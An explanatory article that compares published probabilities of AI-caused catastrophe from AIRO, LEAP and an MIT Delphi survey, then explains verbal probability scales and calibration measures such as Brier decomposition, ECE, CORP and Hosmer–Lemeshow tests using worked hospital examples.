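Third, taking medians may cause part of the drop. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, a second gives 5% for both dates, and a third gives 5% and 9%. The median is 5% at both dates, which implies no risk between 2030 and 2050, although two of the three forecasters expect a risk of about 4% in that period. The median cumulative probability never falls over time, but the hazards calculated from it may not match what most of the forecasters believe. It is safer to calculate each forecaster's hazard first and then take the median.

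The median can also hide how the forecasts are distributed. For 2050, the four models' forecasts had a median of 6% and ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12%. Since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three models therefore gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, at least three times Opus 5's forecast. The mean of all four is 5.25%.

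AIRO's figures may have changed since launch. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wrote in October that AIRO's estimate was less than 5% by 2050. This need not conflict with the 6% at launch, since the dashboard updates weekly. If the figure for 2030 stayed at 0.47%, a figure below 5% for 2050 would lower the hazard for 2031 to 2050 to at most 0.23% a year.

### Three studies of catastrophe

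AIRO's 0.47% by 2030 looks impossible to reconcile with another widely reported figure, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. The second figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts led from MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi survey, participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, dividing 100 points among five levels of severity from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

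A third set of figures comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which asked about catastrophes.

| | AIRO | LEAP, wave 9 | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Four AI models (median) | Experts (median) | Experts (mean) |
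| Date | 10 September 2026 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Late 2025 |
| Catastrophe | AI-caused event that kills at least 10% of the world's population | AI-caused death, within five years, of more than 10% of people alive at the start | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| Period | To the end of 2030 | To 2030 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
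| Assumed scenario | None | None | No additional measures against AI risks |
| Probability | 0.47% | 0.3% | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| Average hazard | 0.11% a year | 0.07% a year | 4.8% a year |

The difference in period explains little of the gap between the MIT and AIRO figures. At a hazard of 4.8% a year, the MIT figure becomes 18.8% over the 4.3 years that AIRO's forecast covers. It is then 40 times as high as AIRO's, compared with 46 times before the conversion.

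The choice between means and medians could matter more. A few very high answers raise the mean but barely change the median. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10% for the same question. If the answers in the MIT study were similarly skewed, its median would be a little over half its mean, and the gap with AIRO would shrink to a factor of about 22.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the event is defined. LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability and, in a separate estimate, a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15.5% by 2031, although a product of medians is only approximate. The same panel, in the same few weeks, therefore rated the smaller event about fifty times as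 probable as the global catastrophe. The MIT figure is 72 times LEAP's 0.3% for the global catastrophe, but 1.4 times the 15.5% for the smaller event.

The smaller event also differs from the MIT definition. It requires only 50 deaths and can result from any use of AI, which should make it more probable. But the MIT definition covers outcomes that LEAP's definition leaves out, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

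Unlike AIRO's forecast, LEAP's answers about the smaller event come close to a constant hazard. A 62% chance by the end of 2050 is equivalent to a constant 3.9% a year. At that rate, the probability would reach 17% to 20% by 2031 and 29% to 31% by 2035, depending on whether the period includes the named year. The panel's answers imply 15.5% and 31%.

Converting a probability of a million deaths into a probability of 800 million, roughly 10% of the world's population, depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises, so there is no general formula. If the probability were inversely proportional to the toll, 21.5% for a million deaths would become 0.03% for 800 million. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of the toll, the result would be 0.76%. AIRO's 0.47% lies between the two, so the difference in scale alone could explain the whole gap, but nobody has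 the data to say which rule is right.

Thresholds in money make comparison harder still. For its forecasts of harm from AI incidents, AIRO treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damage as equivalent, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the $100 billion in the MIT definition equals about 45,000 deaths, so the definition's other threshold, a million deaths, is 22 times as high. In LEAP's smaller event, the threshold for damage is the higher one, at about 900 times the $110 million that fifty deaths equal. Forecasters in the same survey may therefore be answering quite different questions, depending on whether they think about money or deaths.

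Forecasting questions do not always make clear what counts as damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares forecasts from two prediction sites, Manifold and Metaculus. In the comments, a reader asks whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular would count as a disaster. The reply is that two of the questions do not explicitly exclude it, although their creators probably had something more direct in mind.

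News coverage of the figures leaves out much of this detail. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a risk of about 20% that AI will acquire dangerous weapons skills or do damage that "could kill millions", and gives the broader definition further down. A reader who stops after the first sentence would mistake a probability that also covers a large financial loss and several other harms for a probability of mass death.

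### Combining risks and scenarios

The MIT study found that 18 of its 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because they did not ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". If every catastrophe fell under several headings, the chance of at least one could be as low as the highest figure for a single risk, 21.5%.

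The assumed scenario also changes the numbers. When experts in the MIT study assumed that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. In LEAP, the median expert put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and at 1% if it progresses rapidly. The estimate for rapid progress is more than twelve times the estimate for slow progress for 2030, and five times for both 2050 and 2100.

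To get an overall probability from these conditional ones, one has to weight each by the probability of its scenario. The 23% that an earlier LEAP report gave for rapid progress by 2030 is a forecast of the share of the panel that would later say AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out in 2025 that this is not the probability of the scenario. If every panelist were certain that 23% of their colleagues would choose "rapid", the forecast would be 23%, even though all of them might think it impossible for most of the panel to choose it. The institute has since corrected the wording.

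AIRO's models also make conditional forecasts. When each model was asked to assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast for an index of model performance, the forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. Conditional forecasts need more caution than ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

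### The disagreement that remains

AIRO and LEAP use nearly the same question, and neither assumes a scenario, so converting their estimates can do little to reconcile them. For 2050, the AI models' median is 6% and the experts' median is 2%. The models' forecasts were collected about three months later and may reflect new events, but the figures don't show how much that contributed to the difference. The models' highest forecast is five times their lowest, a wider gap than the threefold one between the two medians.

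The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a discussion the institute organised among 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. They all forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI, over the same period, up to 2100. The median forecast was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The odds differ by a factor of 208, or 23 decibans. To move from the sceptical median to the concerned one, a person would need evidence more than 200 times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

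Even when risk estimates are unreliable, converting them to a common scale shows whether two people disagree about the danger or have only answered different questions. It cannot show which of them is right. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that such numbers do not come from any validated model or method.

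### Putting numbers on words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, later told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, he said he personally put the odds at about 65/35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the analysts who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

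Kent proposed fixed numerical meanings for a few phrases, and several institutions now have such scales. US intelligence agencies use one from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203, 2015), and British government analysts use the "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for statements about the climate.

| Expression, with variants | Kent | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
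|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance, remote chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12%, centred on 7% | 1–5% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | – | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| About even, realistic possibility, about as likely as not | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40–50% | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
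| Very likely, highly likely | – | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things on different scales. An event with a probability of 15% is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so everything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", while the American ranges divide the scale from 1% to 99% without overlapping. A probability of 1% therefore counts as "unlikely" in an IPCC report but not in an American intelligence report.

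An estimate of 7% or 22% falls into a gap in the British yardstick. Severity scales can have gaps too. In the definitions MIT FutureTech gave experts in the Delphi study, a "severe" financial loss goes up to $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

All four of these scales are too coarse for rare disasters. AIRO's forecasts of 0.01% for the next year and 0.47% by 2030 are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and both a "remote chance" on the British one, although the second is 47 times the first. ICD 203 has no word for either, because its lowest range starts at 1%. "Very low", which AI developers use in their own risk assessments, doesn't appear on any of the scales.

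A risk stated in words also needs a time period. Under ICD 203, an event with a risk of 2% a year has "almost no chance" of happening this year but is "likely" to happen within 50 years (64%). The range a word covers can also widen when it is converted to a longer period. If an event is "very unlikely" each year, at 5% to 20%, its probability over ten years is between 40% and 89%, which spans "unlikely" to "very likely".

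### How readers interpret the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they conveyed. The answers varied widely, tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and were related to readers' ideology and views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency towards 50% in a later study covering 24 countries, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). Readers therefore tend to overestimate the probability of an event that the IPCC calls "very unlikely". In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

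In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested ways of showing readers the numerical ranges that the ICD 203 standard assigns to probability words. They showed 924 people statements that used these words. One group saw the range in brackets after each word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second group could open the full table in a new window, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth had no guidance. Only the brackets substantially improved agreement with the standard. On average, 66% of interpretations agreed with it when the range was in brackets, compared with 32% when there was no guidance.

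Numerical forecasts of world politics became less accurate when they were rounded to the coarser classes that verbal scales allow. Friedman and colleagues showed this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament. Accuracy fell consistently, including with the classes recommended to intelligence analysts, and the result did not depend on extreme forecasts, short periods or the choice of scoring rule. The detail lost in rounding therefore contained information about what would happen, which weakens the argument that words are better because numbers imply more precision than anyone has.

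The accuracy lost by rounding depends on the forecast. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a probability of 6% but reports it as "very unlikely", and a reader converts that to 12.5%, the middle of the American range, the expected Brier score worsens by the square of the difference, about 0.004. For rarer events, the Brier score changes little even when the relative error is large. An event with a true probability of 0.1% would probably go into the lowest class, whose middle is 3%. Using 3% would worsen the expected Brier score by less than 0.001, but the expected logarithmic score would be more than four times as high, and someone who budgeted for the harm using the 3% figure would set aside thirty times as much as needed.

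## How is the agreement between forecasts and outcomes measured?

Suppose a hospital gives each of 100 patients an estimate of 10%, 30% or 70% for their risk of a complication, and then records who has the complication.

| Estimated risk | Patients | Expected complications | Actual complications | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 4 | 8% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 12 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 12 | 60% |
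| All | 100 | 28 | 28 | 28% |

The hospital expected 28 complications and had 28, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated on average. But the estimates of 10% and 70% were too high, and the estimate of 30% was too low. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls it crude to compare only the overall averages, because errors in different parts of the range can cancel out. The review covers 82 measures, which can give very different results for the same forecasts.

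### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of an event against its forecast probability, so points below the diagonal mean that the forecasts were too high. In the hospital's diagram, the point for the 10% group lies just below the diagonal, at 8%. The point for the 30% group lies well above it, at 40%, and the point for the 70% group lies well below it, at 60%.

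The idea goes back at least to 1920, when a meteorologist named Hallenbeck published a table of six months of rain forecasts (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023, *Smooth ECE*). The table grouped days by the forecast chance of rain, such as 10% to 20%, and gave the share of days in each group on which it rained.

The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* shows how to use the plot on an illustrative set of seasonal forecasts for North America. When these forecasts gave a 65% chance of an unusually warm season, such a season occurred only about 55% of the time. A reader can therefore lower another 65% forecast from the same system to about 55%.

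Forecasters often add a bar chart of how many times they used each probability. The hospital's bars would have heights of 50, 30 and 20. The last bar shows that the point for the 70% group comes from only 20 patients, so one more complication would raise it by five percentage points.

### Splitting the Brier score

The diagram shows where the errors are but not how much they matter. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that measure this.

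Let $z_j$ be the estimate for group $j$, $n_j$ the number of patients in it, $f_j$ the observed frequency, and $\bar y$ the frequency among all $n$ patients. Within a group, the patients who have a complication each add a squared error of $(1-z_j)^2$ and the others each add $z_j^2$. The average is

$$f_j(1-z_j)^2+(1-f_j)z_j^2=(z_j-f_j)^2+f_j(1-f_j).$$

The last term equals $f_j-f_j^2$. Over all patients, $f_j$ averages $\bar y$, and $f_j^2$ averages $\bar y^2$ plus the average of $(f_j-\bar y)^2$. Substituting these gives

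$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j(z_j-f_j)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j(f_j-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

For the hospital, the three parts are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{miscalibration}&=\frac{50(0.02)^2+30(0.10)^2+20(0.10)^2}{100}=0.0052,\\
\text{discrimination}&=\frac{50(0.20)^2+30(0.12)^2+20(0.32)^2}{100}=0.0448,\\
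\text{uncertainty}&=0.28\times0.72=0.2016.
\end{aligned}$$

The Brier score is therefore 0.0052 − 0.0448 + 0.2016 = 0.1620. A hospital that told every patient "28%" would score 0.2016. Sorting the patients into three groups improves that score by 0.0448, and giving the groups slightly wrong probabilities worsens it by 0.0052. If the hospital had said 8%, 40% and 60% instead, it would have scored 0.1568.

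Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, combine the parts into one figure by subtracting miscalibration from discrimination and dividing the result by uncertainty. The hospital's figure is 0.196, so its Brier score is about 20% lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

### Cox's regression

The test for weak calibration uses a regression that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of the estimate and $\pi$ the true risk, the model is

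$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=a+b\,\ell.$$

Calibrated estimates have an intercept of $a=0$ and a slope of $b=1$. The hospital's estimates have log-odds of −2.20, −0.85 and 0.85. The line that best fits its outcomes has an intercept of about −0.08 and a slope of about 0.90. Since the slope is below 1, the hospital's estimates are slightly too extreme overall.

The intercept is the log-odds that the line assigns to an estimate of 50%, so −0.08 means that the line would change 50% to 48%. To check whether the estimates are too high on average, use the intercept from a regression with the slope fixed at 1 instead. For the hospital, that intercept is exactly 0 because the expected and actual totals are equal. Anyone who reports "the calibration intercept" should therefore say which of the two it is. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of a cryptocurrency platform,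 runs both regressions and takes the intercept from the one with the fixed slope. It also replaces any estimate below one in a hundred million with that value, since zero has no log-odds. The log-odds of that value are still −18.4, so a few such estimates can strongly affect the slope.

Neither number shows what is wrong with the hospital's estimates, because they are too high at both ends and too low in the middle, and a straight line cannot follow that pattern. The fitted line changes estimates of 10%, 30% and 70% to 11.3%, 30.1% and 66.6%, while the observed frequencies were 8%, 40% and 60%. It moves the 10% estimate in the wrong direction. The slope is 1.5 between the two lower groups and 0.48 between the two upper groups, and the fitted slope of 0.90 is a compromise. Cox's regression works well when forecasts are too extreme, or too cautious, across the whole range.

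### How bins change the diagram

A computer model usually gives every patient a different estimate, so each estimate can be compared with only one outcome. Analysts therefore group similar estimates into bins, but the measured agreement then depends on where the bins begin and end.

The choice of bins affects how well the hospital's estimates appear to match its outcomes. If one bin covers estimates below 20% and another covers those above, the patients at 30% and 70% share a bin. Their average estimate is 46% and their observed frequency is 48%, so the two ten-point errors nearly cancel and the hospital looks almost perfect. If the boundary is at 50% instead, the lower bin has an average estimate of 17.5% and a frequency of 20%. The upper bin still has an estimate of 70% and a frequency of 60%, so the hospital appears to have a problem only with its high-risk patients.

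Dimitriadis and colleagues found the same problem in real forecasts. For Niamey, they also tested a statistically corrected version of the European ensemble, and its diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width looked drastically different. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts are often no more stable, because many forecasts may fall exactly on the boundary between two bins.

Wide bins hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain so few cases that chance largely determines their results. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the number of forecasts. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), it grows with the cube root of the number of forecasts, and the error shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many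 forecasts and twice as many bins.

### Letting the outcomes choose the bins

The CORP method of Dimitriadis and colleagues avoids the choice by assuming that the true risk never falls as the forecast rises. It therefore treats any drop in the observed frequencies as chance, and removes the drop by averaging neighboring frequencies with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

Consider a clinic that gives ten patients each an estimate of 20%, 40% and 60%, and sees three, two and seven complications. The algorithm goes through the groups from the lowest estimate upwards:

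1. It starts with the 20% group, where the observed frequency is 30%.
2. It moves to the 40% group, where the frequency is only 20%. This breaks the rule, so it merges the two groups. They have 5 complications among 20 patients, or 25%.
3. It checks whether the merged group has a lower frequency than any group before it. If so, it would merge again, but here no group comes before.
4. It moves to the 60% group. The frequency there is 70%, which is higher than 25%, so it stops.

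The line in the diagram is then flat at 25% between estimates of 20% and 40%, and rises to 70% at an estimate of 60%. Each flat stretch acts as a bin, and nobody had to choose its endpoints. The first hospital's frequencies of 8%, 40% and 60% already rise, so the algorithm does not change them.

CORP also splits the Brier score differently. Miscalibration is now the score of the original forecasts minus the corrected score, which is the score after replacing each forecast with the algorithm's figure. Discrimination is the score from always stating the base rate minus the corrected score. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that both parts are never negative and that they equal Murphy's whenever the frequencies already rise with the forecasts. For the clinic, Murphy's formula gives a miscalibration of 0.0200 and a discrimination of 0.0467, while CORP gives 0.0183 and 0.0450. Murphy's discrimination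 figure includes the separation of the patients at 20% from those at 40%, even though the clinic put them in the wrong order.

The difference is much greater when every estimate is unique. Suppose six patients have estimates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and the second, fifth and sixth have a complication. As Lane explains, Murphy's discrimination and uncertainty terms then cancel, so the whole Brier score of 0.205 counts as miscalibration. CORP merges the second, third and fourth patients into a group with a frequency of one in three, which gives a miscalibration of 0.094. This result is still unreliable with so few patients, since the algorithm would change the estimate of 50% to 100%. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far the line could depart from it by chance.

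In their simulations, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than ordinary bins at every sample size, though a very small number of bins did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat. CORP's assumption that the curve rises can also hide a real fault. If a model gives its highest estimates to patients who are actually at low risk, CORP will flatten the resulting drop in the curve as if it were noise, however many patients there are.

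The split helps to explain the results at Niamey. The European ensemble scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from stating the base rate every day, because its miscalibration of 0.066 was larger than its discrimination of 0.044. Statistical correction cut the miscalibration to 0.018 and the score to 0.232, but it also lowered the discrimination to 0.030. A separate model that learned from past data did best, with a score of 0.206, a miscalibration of 0.017 and a discrimination of 0.056.

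### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes it as the common summary of overconfidence in neural networks. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\right|,$$

where $\bar p_b$ is the average forecast in bin $b$ and $\bar y_b$ the observed frequency. With its three groups as bins, the hospital has an ECE of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, so its estimates are off by six percentage points on average.

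The ECE for the same 100 patients changes with the choice of bins. It is 0.04 with a boundary at 50%, 0.02 with a boundary at 20%, and 0 if all the patients share one bin. Merging bins can only lower the ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors within a bin can cancel. With unlimited data, a binned ECE therefore tends to understate the true error.

In small samples the error goes the other way, and the ECE is too high. Chance moves each frequency a little away from the true risk, and the ECE counts every gap as positive, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts score above zero on average. If someone correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, the expected ECE is 0.12 after ten tosses, 0.04 after a hundred and 0.013 after a thousand. A perfectly calibrated hospital that gave these 100 estimates would have an expected ECE of 0.053, so this hospital's 0.06 is hardly evidence of miscalibration.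 Murphy's miscalibration term has the same bias. Its expected value for a perfectly calibrated hospital is 0.0051, and this hospital got 0.0052.

With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, chance alone would produce an ECE of only about 0.017. Comparing two models' ECEs is therefore misleading if one model was tested on many more cases than the other.

Another weakness of the standard ECE is that, when a model chooses among several answers, it checks only the probability of the model's top answer. A model that reads scans could be well calibrated when its top answer is "benign" and still badly misjudge the small probability of cancer on the same scans. Lane notes that this can matter for safety when less likely outcomes have severe consequences.

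### Alternatives without bins

The ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on 100 days and it rains on 50 of them. Her calibration is perfect, so her ECE is zero. If she had instead said 50.1% on the wet days and 49.9% on the dry ones, and each number had its own bin, her ECE would have been 0.499 out of a maximum of 1, even though her forecasts would have been slightly better.

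Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE prevents this by averaging the differences between outcomes and forecasts at each point on the probability scale, giving the most weight to the forecasts nearest that point. It then adds up the sizes of these averages across the scale. In the rain example, the forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% are so close that their opposite errors mostly cancel.

The width of the neighbourhood matters as much as the width of a bin, but SmoothECE sets it automatically, in proportion to the error it measures. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that if SmoothECE is 0.05, the forecasts could be made perfectly calibrated by moving them no more than five percentage points on average. In one of their examples, the ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138.

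*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether someone who had studied a forecaster's record could improve the forecaster's future forecasts. The method uses part of the data to learn whether each forecast is too high or too low, then tests those predictions on the rest. For each test case, it records the outcome minus the forecast if it predicted "too low", and the forecast minus the outcome if it predicted "too high". The average of these differences is the estimated calibration error.

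For the hospital's 100 patients, this method gives 0.06 if it has learned the right direction for all three groups, and 0.04 if it gets the 10% group wrong. Mistakes in learning can only lower the expected result, which is zero when the forecasts are calibrated. So the method tends to understate the error, whereas a binned ECE tends to overstate it in small samples. Berta and colleagues tested the method on problems based on real models, where the true error was known, and it was among the most accurate of 17 methods for yes-or-no outcomes.

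### Which measures to report

Medical statisticians generally prefer a plot to a single number. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assess 32 performance measures, including six of calibration. They recommend four things as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the estimates for patients with and without the event, and a measure of whether the model leads to better decisions.

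Good calibration and discrimination do not show that a model is worth using, so its usefulness for decisions is measured separately. For example, doctors often recommend advanced surgery when a model estimates at least a 10% risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found. The usual measure of usefulness is net benefit. It equals the share of all patients who rightly get treatment, minus the product of the share who get it unnecessarily and the odds of the threshold, which are 1/9 for a 10% threshold.

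Suppose the first hospital gives a preventive drug to patients with an estimated risk above 35%. Only the 20 patients at 70% get it, and the net benefit is 0.12 − 0.08 × 0.35/0.65 = 0.077. The 30 patients at 30% don't get it, although 40% of them have a complication. Treating them as well would raise the net benefit to 0.100, which is equivalent to rightly treating about two more patients per hundred. If the threshold were 20%, these patients would get the drug anyway, so the wrong estimate would do no harm.

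Someone who publishes only a few different risk estimates can do better by publishing a table of how many times each estimate was given and how often the event followed than by choosing a measure, because readers can use the table to calculate every measure discussed so far. For thousands of different estimates, a CORP diagram and the matching split of the Brier score are probably the best replacement for the table. An ECE alone gives too little information, particularly without the number of cases and the bins.

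### Errors among very small probabilities

Most of these measures are barely affected by errors that are large in relative terms but small in percentage points. Lane's example is forecasts of 0.1% for events that happen 1% of the time. Suppose a second hospital gives each of 10,000 patients an estimate of 0.1%, so it expects 10 complications, but 100 occur.

| Measure | First hospital (100 patients) | Second hospital (10,000 patients at 0.1%) |
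|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| Miscalibration in the Brier score | 0.0052 | 0.00008 |
| Miscalibration in the logarithmic score | 0.0125 | 0.0141 |
| Actual divided by expected complications | 1 | 10 |
| Intercept with the slope fixed at 1 | 0 | 2.31 |

The second hospital underestimated the danger tenfold, but the ECE and the Brier score rate it as much better calibrated than the first. SmoothECE and V-ECE have the same problem when they measure gaps in percentage points. A reliability diagram with ordinary axes does too, because the second hospital's point would appear to lie on the diagonal. On log-odds axes, its error would be as visible as that of a 10% forecast for something that happens 53% of the time.

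*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores in terms of decisions. If someone takes a precaution whenever the forecast risk exceeds some threshold, a wrong forecast leaves them worse off only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the true risk. The Brier score averages these losses over all thresholds from 0% to 100% with equal weight. Confusing 0.1% with 1% affects only the thresholds in between, which are 0.9% of the range. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 53%.

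The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat small differences between small probabilities so seriously. His objection is fair for everyday events, but for severe harms, the thresholds that matter are low. If an accident would cost a thousand times as much as preventing it, the precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%.

A more practical drawback is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a wrong forecast of 0% or 100%. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues describe, the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite logarithmic score, while Trinity College Dublin had an ordinary one of 0.587. Yet the Korean agency had the better Brier score, 0.184 compared with 0.193.

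The ratio of actual to expected events is easier to interpret and can become infinite only if the forecasts add up to zero. However, errors can cancel, as they did in the first hospital. Calculating the ratio separately for each tenfold range of forecasts (0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and so on) makes this much less likely.

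## How many outcomes does it take to show that forecasts are miscalibrated?

In the first hospital, 30 patients had an estimated risk of 30%, which implied nine complications, but 12 of them had one. The estimate may have been too low, or those patients may have been unlucky. Even if each patient's risk were exactly 30%, a group of 30 would have exactly nine complications only about 16% of the time.

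The standard error measures how far an observed frequency typically strays from the true risk by chance. For $n$ independent cases with risk $p$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 30 patients at 30%, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points, so the observed 40% is only 1.2 standard errors above the estimate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. In about 95% of samples, the observed frequency falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true risk. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) draws ranges of this kind as bars along the diagonal of its reliability diagrams. A point outside its bar is evidence against the forecast. All three of the hospital's points would fall inside their bars.

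| Estimated risk | Patients | Observed frequency | 95% range if the estimate is right | Chance of a result at least this far off in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 8% | 2% to 18% | 43% |
| 30% | 30 | 40% | 14% to 46% | 16% |
| 70% | 20 | 60% | 50% to 90% | 23% |

### Three tests

The last column comes from the binomial test. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), written for banks and their supervisors, describes it as the natural way to check a single forecast level. It adds up the probabilities of all results at least as bad as the one observed:

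$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

If 30 patients each have a 30% risk of a complication, the probability that 12 or more will have one is 16%. By convention, analysts reject an estimate when this probability is below 5%, which here would take at least 14 complications.

An analyst who tests many groups separately will eventually reject a good estimate by chance. With independent groups each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for three groups and 40% for ten. Repeating a test after every new outcome also raises the chance of a false alarm, unless the test is designed to run continuously.

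The Hosmer–Lemeshow test avoids this by combining the groups into one figure. For each group, it squares the difference between expected and actual events and divides by the variance that chance alone would produce:

$$T=\sum_j\frac{(n_jp_j-d_j)^2}{n_jp_j(1-p_j)},$$

where $d_j$ is the number of events in group $j$. For the hospital,

$$T=\frac{(5-4)^2}{4.5}+\frac{(9-12)^2}{6.3}+\frac{(14-12)^2}{4.2}=2.60.$$

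If the estimates are calibrated, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. With three groups, calibrated estimates would give a $T$ of 2.60 or more 46% of the time, and $T$ would have to reach 7.81 to reject calibration at the 5% level.

That count of degrees of freedom applies to estimates made before anyone knew the outcomes. When analysts have fitted a model to the same patients, they usually subtract two, because the fitting has already pulled the estimates towards the outcomes. Subtracting two by mistake would change the hospital's 46% to 11%. The usual subtraction can also fail for models with many parameters. In simulations with 100 cases, *A generalized Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for a family of generalized linear models* found that one version of the test rejected correct models about 5% of the time when they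 had 2 parameters, but only 0.1% of the time when they had 50.

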